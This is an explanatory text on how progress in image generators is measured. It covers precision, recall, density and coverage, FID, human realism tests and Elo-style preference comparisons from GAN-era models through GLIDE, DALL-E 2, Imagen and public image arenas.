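Sajjadi and colleagues proposed reporting two numbers, precision for realism and recall for variety. To estimate them, they pooled the Inception features of both sets, sorted them into 20 clusters and compared the share of real images (p) in each cluster with the share of generated images (q). A weight λ sets how the comparison divides the blame between the two kinds of fault:

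precision = sum over clusters of min(λp, q)

recall = sum over clusters of min(p, q/λ)

Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, but the generator draws only cats. With λ = 2, precision is min(1, 1) + min(1, 0) = 1 and recall is min(0.5, 0.5) + min(0.5, 0) = 0.5. Every generated image is plausible, but half the real variety is missing. Other values of λ give other pairs, so the method produces a curve instead of a single pair.

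Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, found that this method could fail badly. When they restricted a GAN to its most typical and best-looking faces, its precision went down. They suspected that the similar faces had crowded into clusters containing hardly any real ones. Their replacement, which became the usual version, never mixes the two sets:

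1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and compute their features with VGG-16, another classifier trained on ImageNet.
2. For each real image, find the distance to its third-nearest neighbour among the other real images, and draw a sphere of that radius around it.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one of these spheres.
4. Draw spheres around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one of them.

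Using the third neighbour is a compromise, because larger spheres leave fewer gaps but include more empty space. Inception features gave similar results.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried the measure on several versions of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. Two versions had nearly equal FIDs but clearly different precision. One produced good faces with limited variety, while almost every face from the other was visibly broken.

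### How one odd photograph inflates the score

An example with a single feature shows how the method works and where it can go wrong. Suppose five real images have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and five generated images have the values 0.5, 7, 9, 13 and 16. The real image at 10 is an outlier, such as a drawing among photographs. With one feature, each sphere is an interval, and here it reaches to the second-nearest neighbour to keep the arithmetic short.

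| Real image | Radius | Interval | Generated images inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 | none |
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 7, 9, 13, 16 |

All five generated images lie inside some real image's interval, so precision is 100%. Without the oddity it would be 20%. Recall is also 100%, because the generated images are so scattered that their own intervals are wide. The interval around 0.5 runs from −8 to 9 and contains four real images, and the one around 7 runs from 1 to 13 and contains the fifth.

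Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage to fix this. Both use only the spheres around real images. Density counts how many spheres each generated image falls into, so it rewards images in crowded regions:

density = (total count of generated images inside spheres) ÷ (k × number of generated images)

Here k is the rank of the neighbour that sets the radius. Coverage is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image. In the example, the table's last column has six entries, so density is 6 ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.6. Three of the five intervals contain a generated image, so coverage is 60%.

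| | Without the oddity | With the oddity |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 20% | 100% |
| Density | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 50% | 60% |

Density still triples, so it reduces the damage without removing it. Coverage barely moves.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argued that outliers would matter little in a large set, because few generated images would land in the sparse regions where spheres are too big. When they scored single images, though, they discarded the larger half of the spheres as a precaution. Naeem and colleagues found that outliers matter for whole sets too. They set aside the most atypical of StyleGAN's face and bedroom images, which tended to be distorted, and then added them back. This made the generator look more varied, raising recall by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

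Precision and recall also have no fixed value that indicates a perfect match. When Naeem and colleagues drew both sets from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67. Density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97, close to the values their formulas predict for identical distributions.

### From BigGAN-deep to guided diffusion

Precision and recall can show what improved when diffusion models overtook GANs on ImageNet. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* compares Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model of May 2021 with BigGAN-deep, the strongest version of BigGAN, a GAN from 2018. Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed most scores with their own code, including those in this table, so differences in protocol should be small.

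| Image width | Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 6.02 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 128 pixels | guided diffusion | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 256 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 256 pixels | guided diffusion | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 512 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 512 pixels | guided diffusion | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Recall rose at every size, and precision fell, so by these measures the whole gain was in variety. The example images fit this reading. Dhariwal and Nichol judged the two models' images about equally good, but only the diffusion model produced single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads, and a tench (a freshwater fish) without a person holding it.

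The result does not hold for every dataset. On bedrooms, horses and cats, the diffusion model without guidance beat StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 by 0.05 to 0.08 in precision and 0.03 to 0.09 in recall.

On ImageNet, the date of the advance depends on the measure. Measured by FID, it came in May 2021, while precision shows no advance. Measured by recall, it came earlier, because VQ-VAE-2, a 2019 model that predicts image codes much as DALL-E does, already had a recall of 0.57, though its precision was only 0.36. By February 2021, an earlier diffusion model by Dhariwal and Nichol had reached a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.62. The guided model added high precision without BigGAN-deep's low recall, a combination that a chart of either measure alone would not show.

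### Trading variety for realism

Users of a trained GAN can trade variety for realism through a setting called truncation. BigGAN draws its random input numbers from a bell curve, and truncation excludes the extreme values, so the generator makes only fairly typical images. StyleGAN's version pulls every input towards the average. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that precision rises and recall falls as truncation gets stronger. At full strength, StyleGAN produces the same average face every time, with high precision and zero recall.

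Guidance has a similar effect in diffusion models. Dhariwal and Nichol measured this effect at 256 pixels. They used the older, classifier-based form of guidance, in which a scale of 1 already changes the images.

| Model and setting | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
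| BigGAN-deep, no truncation | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

At scale 10, the diffusion model has slightly higher precision and recall than BigGAN-deep, but its FID is about two points worse. FID must therefore depend on something that neither measure captures, such as how often each kind of image appears. Precision and recall depend mostly on whether the sets of real and generated images overlap, and much less on whether the proportions are right.

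The table also explains why guidance improved diffusion models' FIDs so much. The unguided model's samples were varied enough that guidance could reduce their variety and still cut FID by more than half. BigGAN-deep, by contrast, had a recall of 0.28 even before truncation. In tests of StyleGAN variants, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID favoured high recall over high precision. They also note that truncation often worsens a GAN's FID, but that researchers still used it for the pictures they showed. Published GAN scores and pictures therefore often came from different settings, as they later did for GLIDE.

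Dhariwal and Nichol compared classifier guidance in their diffusion model with truncation in BigGAN-deep at 128 pixels, across the full range of both settings. Guidance gave the better combination of precision and recall only up to a certain precision, beyond which BigGAN-deep reached precision values that the diffusion model could not.

### More precise than real photographs

A precision of 0.87 doesn't mean that 87% of the images look real, since real photographs score lower than that. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ImageNet's validation photographs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66. Several generators had a precision above 0.80, and BAR-L scored higher than the photographs on both measures, with a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.68.

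Real collections contain unusual pictures, which may lie outside every sphere. A generator that avoids them gets higher precision without making any single image more convincing. The retrained generators from the same paper fit this explanation. In all five pairs that Yang and colleagues list, retraining lowered precision by 0.01 to 0.05 and raised recall by 0.03 to 0.11, yet people preferred the retrained generators' images.

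If real photographs score roughly 0.75 on precision, the guided model's 0.82 is closer to them than BigGAN-deep's 0.87, so BigGAN-deep's lead may not be an advantage. The comparison is only approximate because the two papers used different code. Scoring close to photographs also isn't enough to show that a model is better. The unguided diffusion model, with precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.63, comes closer to the photographs' scores than the guided model does, but its FID is more than twice as high and its Inception Score is much lower.

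### Simple tests that every measure failed

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected the known failures of such measures and turned them into simple checks. They tested six pairs of measures, each with one score for realism and one for variety, on artificial data for which they knew the correct answer. In one check, the generated data gradually lose nine of ten clusters. Most checks have two criteria, one for moving in the right direction and one for coming close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. Of the 30 criteria for each measure, precision met 11, density 18, recall 9 and coverage 13. No measure did better than density for realism or coverage for variety.

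All the measures share two failures that matter for images. None gave stable values once the samples exceeded 1,000 points, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable. None reliably detected a large difference in one feature when many other features were identical, because the measures rely on straight-line distance, and one bad feature among thousands barely changes it. A hand with six fingers in an otherwise normal photograph may be a fault of this kind.

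Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They accept comparisons between generators, provided that researchers check which of a measure's failures could affect the result. Real images look nothing like the artificial clusters in their tests, but they argue that a measure that fails in many simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a good reason to distrust the measures, but it does not show how large the errors are on ImageNet. Errors large enough to explain the 0.05 difference in precision between BigGAN-deep and guided diffusion could still be too small to explain the 0.24 difference in recall.

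### Counting each generated image once

In coverage, as in recall, one generated image can cover many real ones. In the example on a line, the image at 0.5 covered both 0 and 1. To fix this, *CADMA* (2026) proposes pairing real images one-to-one with generated images inside their spheres and finding the largest possible number of pairs. It also caps every radius at the average. The average here is 2.8, so the interval around 10 shrinks to 7.2 to 12.8 and contains only the image at 9. Two pairs are possible, 0 with 0.5 and 10 with 9, which gives a score of 40% instead of 60%.

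The images left without a partner give two further scores. Real images that have a generated image in range but no partner indicate content that the generator produces too rarely. Generated images that have a real image in range but no partner indicate content that it produces too often.

In four controlled tests with a known correct answer, the new score was off by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.209 for coverage and 0.213 for recall. Clipped Coverage, another recent measure, came close at 0.035. The large gap between the new score and the older measures is more convincing because some of the tests follow set-ups from earlier papers, including the one that proposed Clipped Coverage.

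The paper also rescored ImageNet generators with features from DINOv2, the network trained without labels, using 25,000 images from each:

| Model | Precision | Paired coverage | Drawn too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.531 | 0.461 | 0.113 |
| 2021 diffusion, no guidance | 0.512 | 0.492 | 0.027 |
| 2021 diffusion, guided | 0.589 | 0.674 | 0.034 |
| 2021 diffusion, guided and enlarged | 0.619 | 0.710 | 0.039 |

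With the second network's features, precision improves as well as variety. The gain in variety from GANs to diffusion on ImageNet therefore appears with both networks, but whether realism also improved depends on which one supplies the features.

Even the new coverage score can rise when variety falls. For DiT, a diffusion model from 2023, much stronger guidance raised it from 0.786 to 0.826. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two settings using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains. For 100 images of one class, the Vendi score fell from 14.2 to 5.6, compared with 15.9 for real photographs. Coverage rose anyway because more of the generated images looked like real ones and so matched them. The score for content generated too often did reflect this loss of variety, rising from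 0.042 to 0.145.

### Text-to-image models in 2021 and 2022

Researchers published few precision and recall scores for the text-to-image models of those years, so the argument that variety drove part of the fall in COCO FID rests on analogy with ImageNet. On ImageNet, switching from a GAN to guided diffusion cut FID by a third at 256 pixels, while precision, measured with the usual features, fell. GLIDE's and Imagen's record FIDs also came from weak guidance, which preserves variety. Some of the 15-point drop from LAFITE to GLIDE may therefore reflect more varied images rather than more realistic ones.

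The ImageNet results cannot show how large that part was, because BigGAN-deep and the diffusion model learned from the same photographs, whereas LAFITE and GLIDE differed in training data as well as design. The ImageNet results also cannot show when a trend break in text-to-image generation occurred. More variety also would not explain why FID and human judgments differ on which models are best. Stein and colleagues tested that explanation on other image collections and rejected it.

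Computing precision and recall on the old COCO images would help only partly, because with one image per caption, the differences between captions force the images to differ. A model that always drew the same dog for "a dog on a beach" could still have high recall. Variety across a whole set can even rise while variety within each class falls. With DiT, stronger guidance raised the Vendi score, a measure of variety computed here with Inception features, from 89 to 130 for the whole set but lowered the average within a class from 5.5 to 3.3. Researchers would need many images per caption to find out whether text-to-image models became more varied in what they draw for one prompt.

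## What human judgements show

Researchers ask people three different questions about generated images: whether an image is real, which of two images is better or looks more real, and which of the two fits the prompt. The answers can favour different models. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people rate images on five-point scales. LAFITE, the GAN from November 2021, averaged 1.77 for realism, while a small public version of GLIDE averaged 2.56. LAFITE scored higher for matching the caption, with 3.73 against 2.96. A finding that people preferred one model therefore means little unless we know what they were asked.

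### Real or fake

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, made a benchmark of the first question. Each person sees 50 real and 50 generated images, one at a time and without a time limit, and knows that half of them are real. The score is the share of wrong answers:

error rate = (real images called fake + generated images called real) ÷ 100

Out of 100 images, someone who calls 12 photographs fake and 20 generated images real has an error rate of 32%. Pure guessing gives 50%, and a rate above 50% means the generated images look more real than the photographs.

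Zhou and colleagues hired 30 people per model, each of whom first had to pass a test by scoring at least 65% on both real and fake images. They also tried a timed version, which flashes each image for between a tenth of a second and a full second. The exposure gets shorter while a person keeps answering correctly and longer after mistakes, until it settles near the shortest time the person needs to tell real from fake. Both versions ranked the face generators in the same order, but the timed one cost six times as much.

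The results depended heavily on the subject and size of the images. StyleGAN's faces at 64 pixels had an error rate of 50.7%, so this version of the test had no room left for improvement as early as 2019. At 1,024 pixels, StyleGAN's best result was 27.6%. BigGAN's images fooled people about 20% of the time for lemons and about 2% for baseball players.

Among the six face generators, the error rate had almost no relation to FID (the rank correlation was −0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement). Part of the reason is truncation, which trades variety for realism. At 1,024 pixels, it raised StyleGAN's error rate from 19.0% to 27.6% and worsened its FID from 4.4 to 13.8. People who judge one image at a time can't notice the missing variety, but FID penalises it, so this disagreement does not prove that FID is wrong.

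### Forty-one generators

Stein and colleagues ran a much larger experiment of this kind and checked whether variety could explain the disagreement. They tested 41 generators: 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the FFHQ portraits and 8 on the LSUN bedrooms. None had been trained on outside images. 1,036 people gave about 207,000 answers, with at least 25 people for each generator. Everyone practised on 40 images, then judged 200 more, and learned the correct answer after each one. The researchers switched truncation off and, with one deliberate exception, chose the settings that gave each model its best FID.

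Diffusion models had the highest error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, by a statistically significant margin over the other types. On portraits they tied with the GANs, but this is weak evidence because the comparison included only one diffusion model, and its images had an FID of 8.11 instead of the 4.98 its developers had published.

The table shows some of the sharpest conflicts between FID and the error rate. "2021 diffusion" is Dhariwal and Nichol's model, and latent diffusion is the design behind Stable Diffusion.

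| Collection | Generator | FID (lower is better) | Error rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | 2021 diffusion, no guidance | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| ImageNet | 2021 diffusion, guided | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| ImageNet | latent diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN | 2.65 | 21.7% |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
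| Bedrooms | 2021 diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Portraits | StyleGAN2-ADA | 5.30 | 21.5% |
| Portraits | Projected GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% |

FID fell by 63% from BigGAN to StyleGAN-XL, but people were no more likely to mistake StyleGAN-XL's images for photographs. StyleGAN-XL uses the same kind of pre-trained discriminator as Projected GAN. On bedrooms and portraits, Projected GAN had a better FID than the older GANs but fooled far fewer people. This is the strongest evidence that such a discriminator can create a break in FID without a matching gain in realism.

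FID also hid a gain, since the unguided diffusion model fooled people much more often than BigGAN despite its worse FID. Precision was misleading too. It was higher for BigGAN than for the guided diffusion model, but when Stein and colleagues used the image sets Dhariwal and Nichol had released, people found the diffusion images more realistic by nine percentage points. The move from GANs to diffusion therefore improved realism as well.

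### Ruling out variety

FID might conflict with the error rate because diffusion models lack variety, which would lower their FID ranking but doesn't affect the error rate. Stein and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the Vendi score, a measure of variety, separately for each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, a GAN from 2023, was further from the variety of real photographs than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID than many of them, which missing variety can't explain.

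People might also call unusual images fake, which would penalise the more varied generators. On ImageNet and the portraits, the researchers found no relation between how unusual a real photograph was and how many people called it fake. They found a weak relation on CIFAR-10 and bedrooms, but traced it to poor or computer-rendered pictures in the "real" sets. Removing the 6% of bedroom pictures that people most often called fake made the relation disappear.

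Replacing Inception's features with those of DINOv2 removed most of the conflict between FID and human judgements. On CIFAR-10, for example, StyleGAN-XL has a better FID than LSGM, a diffusion model, at 1.87 to 2.12. With DINOv2 features, the same distance favours LSGM, at 148.3 to 204.6. People also made more errors when telling LSGM's images from real ones, at 43.7% to 39.9%. The DINOv2 distance still depends on variety as well as realism. Strong guidance made the diffusion model DiT more convincing, raising the human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, but worsened its DINOv2 distance because its images became less varied.

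The ImageNet results, arranged by date, give a rough history of realism. The highest error rate was 15.8% for BigGAN (September 2018), 26.9% for an enlarged version of the guided diffusion model (May 2021), 30.9% for latent diffusion (December 2021) and 33.0% for strongly guided DiT (December 2022). By AI Impacts' formula, latent diffusion is about five months ahead of the earlier trend and DiT about seven months behind. Neither departure from the trend is clear, because each rate has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.7 points.

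The series can't show whether the first diffusion model broke the trend of the GANs, because BigGAN is the only GAN before it. Zhou and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how fast GANs had been improving. On their five ImageNet classes, the average error rate rose from 7.6% for SN-GAN to 14.4% for BigGAN, which appeared seven months later. That is faster than the 11-point gain from BigGAN to the enlarged diffusion model, which took 32 months. The comparison is loose, because Zhou and colleagues used five classes at 128 pixels, while the series covers all of ImageNet at 256.

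### Turning votes into ratings

Text-to-image researchers more often show two images and ask which is better. The results are win rates, which don't add up from one comparison to the next. Elo ratings do, and reversing the formula for the predicted win rate gives the gap between two models:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(win rate ÷ (1 − win rate))

For a win rate of 87%, the ratio of wins to losses is 0.87 ÷ 0.13 = 6.69. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.826, which multiplied by 400 gives a gap of 330 Elo points. A win rate of 69% gives a gap of 139 points. If model A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A is 200 above C and should win 76% of their comparisons.

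Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E under six conditions, with 1,000 votes on each question. DALL-E's temperature controls how randomly it chooses image codes. "Reranked" means CLIP picked the best of many DALL-E images for each caption, an advantage GLIDE did not get.

| Condition | DALL-E's temperature | GLIDE wins, realism | Gap | GLIDE wins, caption match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
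| No reranking | 1.0 | 91% | 402 | 83% | 275 |
| No reranking | 0.85 | 84% | 288 | 80% | 241 |
| DALL-E reranked | 1.0 | 89% | 363 | 71% | 156 |
| DALL-E reranked | 0.85 | 87% | 330 | 69% | 139 |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 1.0 | 72% | 164 | 63% | 92 |
| DALL-E reranked, GLIDE blurred | 0.85 | 66% | 115 | 61% | 78 |

GLIDE won under every condition, but its lead in realism ranges from 115 to 402 points. For the last two rows, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's images through the grid of codes that DALL-E uses, which removes fine detail. At the lower temperature, this cut the lead in realism from 330 points to 115. About two thirds of that lead therefore came from sharper detail, and the rest from other differences, such as better shapes. Results from blurred FID had suggested the same.

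Sampling error is smaller than these differences. With 1,000 votes, a measured win rate of 87% is consistent with a true rate between about 85% and 89%, or a gap of 300 to 365 points. The treatment of ties also changes the gap. Nichol and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, so a model with 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties would have a win rate of 70% and a gap of 147 points. Dropping the ties would give 75% and 191 points.

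### A chain from DF-GAN to Imagen

Published votes compare several of the best-known models. The first row of the table comes from the DALL-E paper, the second from Nichol and colleagues (with DALL-E reranked at temperature 0.85), and the third from Ramesh and colleagues.

| Step | Date of the newer model | Newer model wins, realism | Gap | Newer model wins, caption match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
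| DF-GAN to DALL-E | February 2021 | 90.0% | 382 | 93.3% | 458 |
| DALL-E to GLIDE | December 2021 | 87% | 330 | 69% | 139 |
| GLIDE to DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 48.9% | −8 | 45.3% | −33 |

These ratings show no break in progress at GLIDE. Realism rose by 382 points in the six months from the early DF-GAN (August 2020) to DALL-E, then by 330 in the ten months from DALL-E to GLIDE. AI Impacts' formula puts GLIDE about five months behind the trend for realism and eight months behind for caption match, although it was ten years ahead on zero-shot FID.

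The first link, however, is measured differently from the others. The 90.0% for DALL-E is the share of captions on which most of five voters chose its image, while the 87% for GLIDE is a share of single votes. If each voter independently chose DALL-E's image 75% of the time, it would win the majority for 90% of captions, and the gap would be about 190 points instead of 382. Real voters tend to agree about the same pair of images, so the true figure probably lies between the two. With 190 points for the first link, GLIDE is almost exactly on trend for realism. Either way, the chain starts with a single GAN, so it can't show whether DALL-E was a break. It also leaves out XMC-GAN, which set its FID record a month before DALL-E.

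In the third link, from GLIDE to DALL-E 2 in early 2022, COCO FID improved although people found DALL-E 2's images no more realistic and slightly worse at matching captions. When Ramesh and colleagues showed people two grids of 16 images for the same caption and asked which was more varied, DALL-E 2 won 70.5% of the time, a gap of 151 points. When they weakened GLIDE's guidance to a scale of 2.0, it came close to DALL-E 2 in realism and caption match, but its images were still less varied. The drop in FID probably reflects this difference in variety, though Ramesh and colleagues used different sampling settings for the votes and for the published FID.

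The chain of comparisons breaks at Imagen because its human evaluation was set up differently from DALL-E 2's. Saharia and colleagues compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, GLIDE, latent diffusion and VQGAN-CLIP, a system that steers an image generator with CLIP. People clearly preferred Imagen to each of them, both for quality and for fit with the prompt. They chose between two sets of eight images for the 200 difficult DrawBench prompts, whereas the comparison of DALL-E 2 with GLIDE used COCO captions for its variety test and pairs of single images for realism.

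The same difference in quality looks larger when voters compare sets of images instead of single images. Suppose one model's image looks better than the other's 60% of the time, and voters judge a set by its average. With eight images on each side, random differences between images partly cancel, and the better model wins about 76% of the votes. The rating gap rises from 70 points to about 200 without any change in the models. If voters instead judge a set by its best or worst image, as Stein and colleagues suspect people do in such tests, the effect is harder to predict.

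Saharia and colleagues compared Imagen with real COCO photographs, and its win rate of 39.5% puts it about 75 points below them. The votes on DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 only compared models with one another, so photographs can't serve as a fixed reference for the whole chain.

### How researchers ran their votes

Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 text-to-image papers, most of them from 2017 to 2022, and found that 17 relied on automatic measures alone. Of the 20 that used human raters, 18 reported the number of images, but only four reported how many people rated each one, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Ten asked people to choose the best image, nine asked for a ranking and three used numerical ratings. These gaps and differences make it hard to track progress across papers, even when each paper's own comparison is sound.

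In the paper's own tests, the wording of the labels made a large difference to how much raters agreed. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For realism, alpha was 0.18 when raters chose from general labels for image quality. It rose to 0.39 when they were asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real and saw a description of each of the five answers. For caption match, more specific labels raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26.

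The choice of raters mattered even more. Otani and colleagues gave the same task to several groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers with a long record of approved jobs rated the realism of Stable Diffusion's images at 3.81 and that of real photographs at 4.78. Workers with the site's "Master" qualification gave 2.65 and 4.58. The Masters spent about twice as long on each image, agreed with one another far more often, and rated the gap between generated and real images twice as large. If an earlier study had used the first group and a later one the Masters, Stable Diffusion's realism score would appear to have fallen by more than a point.

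Too few prompts can also reverse a ranking. Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of their 1,000 COCO captions and recalculated the averages. They needed more than 100 captions to rank four models consistently, and they recommend using more than 500. Many of the papers in their review had used fewer than 100 images per model. Too few raters cause similar errors. With only a few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion sometimes appeared to match captions better than real photographs did.

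*VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) reports a small test run by the model's own developers. Raters scored how well images matched their prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and VQGAN-CLIP scored 4.6, compared with 3.3 and 2.3 for two released versions of GLIDE. The developers gave GLIDE an advantage by using the best of five images for each prompt, but only the first image from VQGAN-CLIP. However, the test had only twelve prompts and probably six raters, since the average ratings for single prompts are all multiples of one sixth. The released GLIDE models were also much smaller than the one in OpenAI's evaluation. The result may hold for those twelve prompts, but it is not evidence that VQGAN-CLIP was ahead of the full GLIDE.

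A human evaluation can collect many ratings and still be a narrow test. *Human Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models on a Multi-Task Benchmark* (2022) collected 3,600 ratings of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, but they came from twenty students and 90 prompts. DALL-E 2 led by 65.7% to 54.4% on counting and by 81.7% to 70.2% on faces, while both models scored about 57% on shapes. A test with more shape prompts and fewer face prompts would have shown a smaller overall lead.

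People's standards for realism also depend on the other images they see. Stein and colleagues drew real ImageNet photographs from the same pool of 2,000 for every generator they tested. People called 14.5% of these photographs fake when the other images came from StyleGAN-XL, and 32.9% when the other images came from strongly guided DiT. Better fakes made people doubt the real photographs more. An image's realism score from 2022 may therefore be higher than the score it would get today from people who have seen several more years of generated pictures.

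### One GAN and three successors on the same scale

Otani and colleagues chose ratings of single images over side-by-side votes because votes only rank the models in one test. When all the competitors are soon out of date, results from different years can't be compared. Their main test had three people rate each image for 1,000 COCO captions:

| Images | Realism | Caption match | FID | CLIP score |
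|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 34.46 | 0.82 |
| GLIDE, small public version | 2.56 | 2.96 | 39.80 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 29.57 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 4.35 | 32.19 | 0.78 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | – | 0.76 |

FID ranks GLIDE last, although people ranked it second for realism, and ranks CogView2 ahead of Stable Diffusion. CLIP score ranks LAFITE above real photographs, probably because LAFITE was trained using CLIP to score its images.

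GLIDE probably matched captions poorly because OpenAI had removed pictures of people from the public version's training data, and COCO captions often mention people. On DrawBench, where fewer prompts mention people, GLIDE and LAFITE scored about the same, 3.41 and 3.35. But the raters agreed much less on DrawBench, which is a reason to be cautious about any DrawBench result. Alpha fell from 0.41 to 0.13 for realism and from 0.48 to 0.19 for the match with the prompt.

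The table includes photographs, so it also shows how far the models still were from matching them. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which appeared in August 2022, nine months after LAFITE, covered 49% of the distance in realism between LAFITE and real photographs. That is a large step, but LAFITE is the only GAN in the test, so there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with. This version of LAFITE was also trained on far fewer captioned images than Stable Diffusion, which may explain part of the difference between the two models.

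The Elo chain suggests that roughly a tenth of the distance to photographs remained in 2022, compared with half on the five-point scale. Even with the lower figure for the first link, DALL-E 2 is at least 500 points above DF-GAN, while Imagen is only about 75 points below photographs. The two estimates use different models and starting points, as well as different scales. In a side-by-side vote, any visible difference between two poor images counts as a full win, whereas someone rating them one at a time may give both a 2.

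### Networks that predict people's choices

Votes are expensive, and a team can't repeat an old experiment with its original voters. HPS, ImageReward and PickScore replace them with networks trained on past human choices. Each network takes a prompt and an image and returns a score s. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict which of two images people chose:

probability of choosing image 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

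Equal scores predict 50%. A lead of one point predicts 73%, which corresponds to 174 Elo points.

HPS learned from choices by members of an online Stable Diffusion community, PickScore from choices by visitors to a web application, and ImageReward from rankings by hired annotators. HPS and PickScore started from CLIP, and ImageReward from BLIP, another network trained on images and captions. Unlike FID, all three networks take the prompt as input and can score a single image.

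A network trained on human judgements could in principle rescore every stored image from 2017 onwards by the same standard. But the training images came mostly from Stable Diffusion and related models, so nobody knows how accurate the scores are for AttnGAN's blotchy scenes. Networks trained on images from 2022 and 2023 may also misjudge images from newer models, as the automatic evaluators of composition did.

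A preference score also loses its value as evidence when developers train on it. LAFITE, which used CLIP in training, got a higher CLIP score than real photographs. Similarly, a generator tuned to raise PickScore may learn the bright colours and polished finish that voters tended to like, and its score will then overstate how much people prefer it. Even without such tuning, a single score mixes beauty with prompt fidelity, so an attractive picture with the wrong number of apples may score higher than a plain but accurate one.

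### Public image arenas

Public arenas collect votes continuously. On a site such as LMArena, a visitor sees two images for the same prompt and picks one without knowing which models made them. Each vote counts towards a shared table of ratings. This solves several of the problems Otani and colleagues found, because many people vote, all models are judged under the same rules, and new models are compared directly with the current leaders.

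Ratings from different dates are still hard to compare. Only the gap between two models' ratings is meaningful, since adding 100 points to every rating would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged. A leader with 1,200 points on one year's table and a leader with 1,250 on the next year's are therefore not necessarily 50 points apart. An analyst needs to calculate both ratings together from the combined votes. Even then, voters may never have compared the two leaders directly, so the gap depends on a chain of comparisons through other models. If the chain has ten links, each with an independent error of 10 points, the total error is about 32 points, but it reaches 100 points if every link errs by 10 points in the newer model's favour.

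This bias can arise even when voters are honest. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest rating. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the winner will on average appear about 15 points better than it is. Votes after the release will correct the rating, but an announcement made on the first day will contain the inflated one. Ratings can also move when visitors change what they ask for. If more of them request posters with writing, models that spell well will rise even though their images are the same as before.

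A chart of the top rating moves in steps because the rating jumps only when a new leader enters. A step counts as a break only if it is larger than the earlier rate of progress would predict for the time that has passed. For example, if three successive leaders arrive six months apart and each beats the last 64% of the time, the top rating rises by 100 points every half-year. If a fourth arrives six months later and beats the third 76% of the time, the top rating rises by 200 points. That is a year's progress in half a year, or a break of six months by AI Impacts' formula.

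When people judge each image as correct or incorrect, a model's score has a fixed zero and does not depend on which rival model it is compared with. Human scores of this kind for GenEval prompts rose steadily from late 2022 to August 2025. They do not measure which of two correct images people would prefer.

The arenas opened after the disputed years, so they can help to date a break in 2021 or 2022 only if their operators add the old models. Direct contests between AttnGAN and a current model would help little, because small changes in a very high win rate greatly change the estimated rating gap. A win rate of 99.9% implies a gap of 1,200 points, and 99.8% implies 1,080, so one careless vote in a thousand can move the estimate by 120 points. To compare the two reliably, the arenas would also need models of intermediate quality, each close enough to the next that people sometimes prefer the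 older one.
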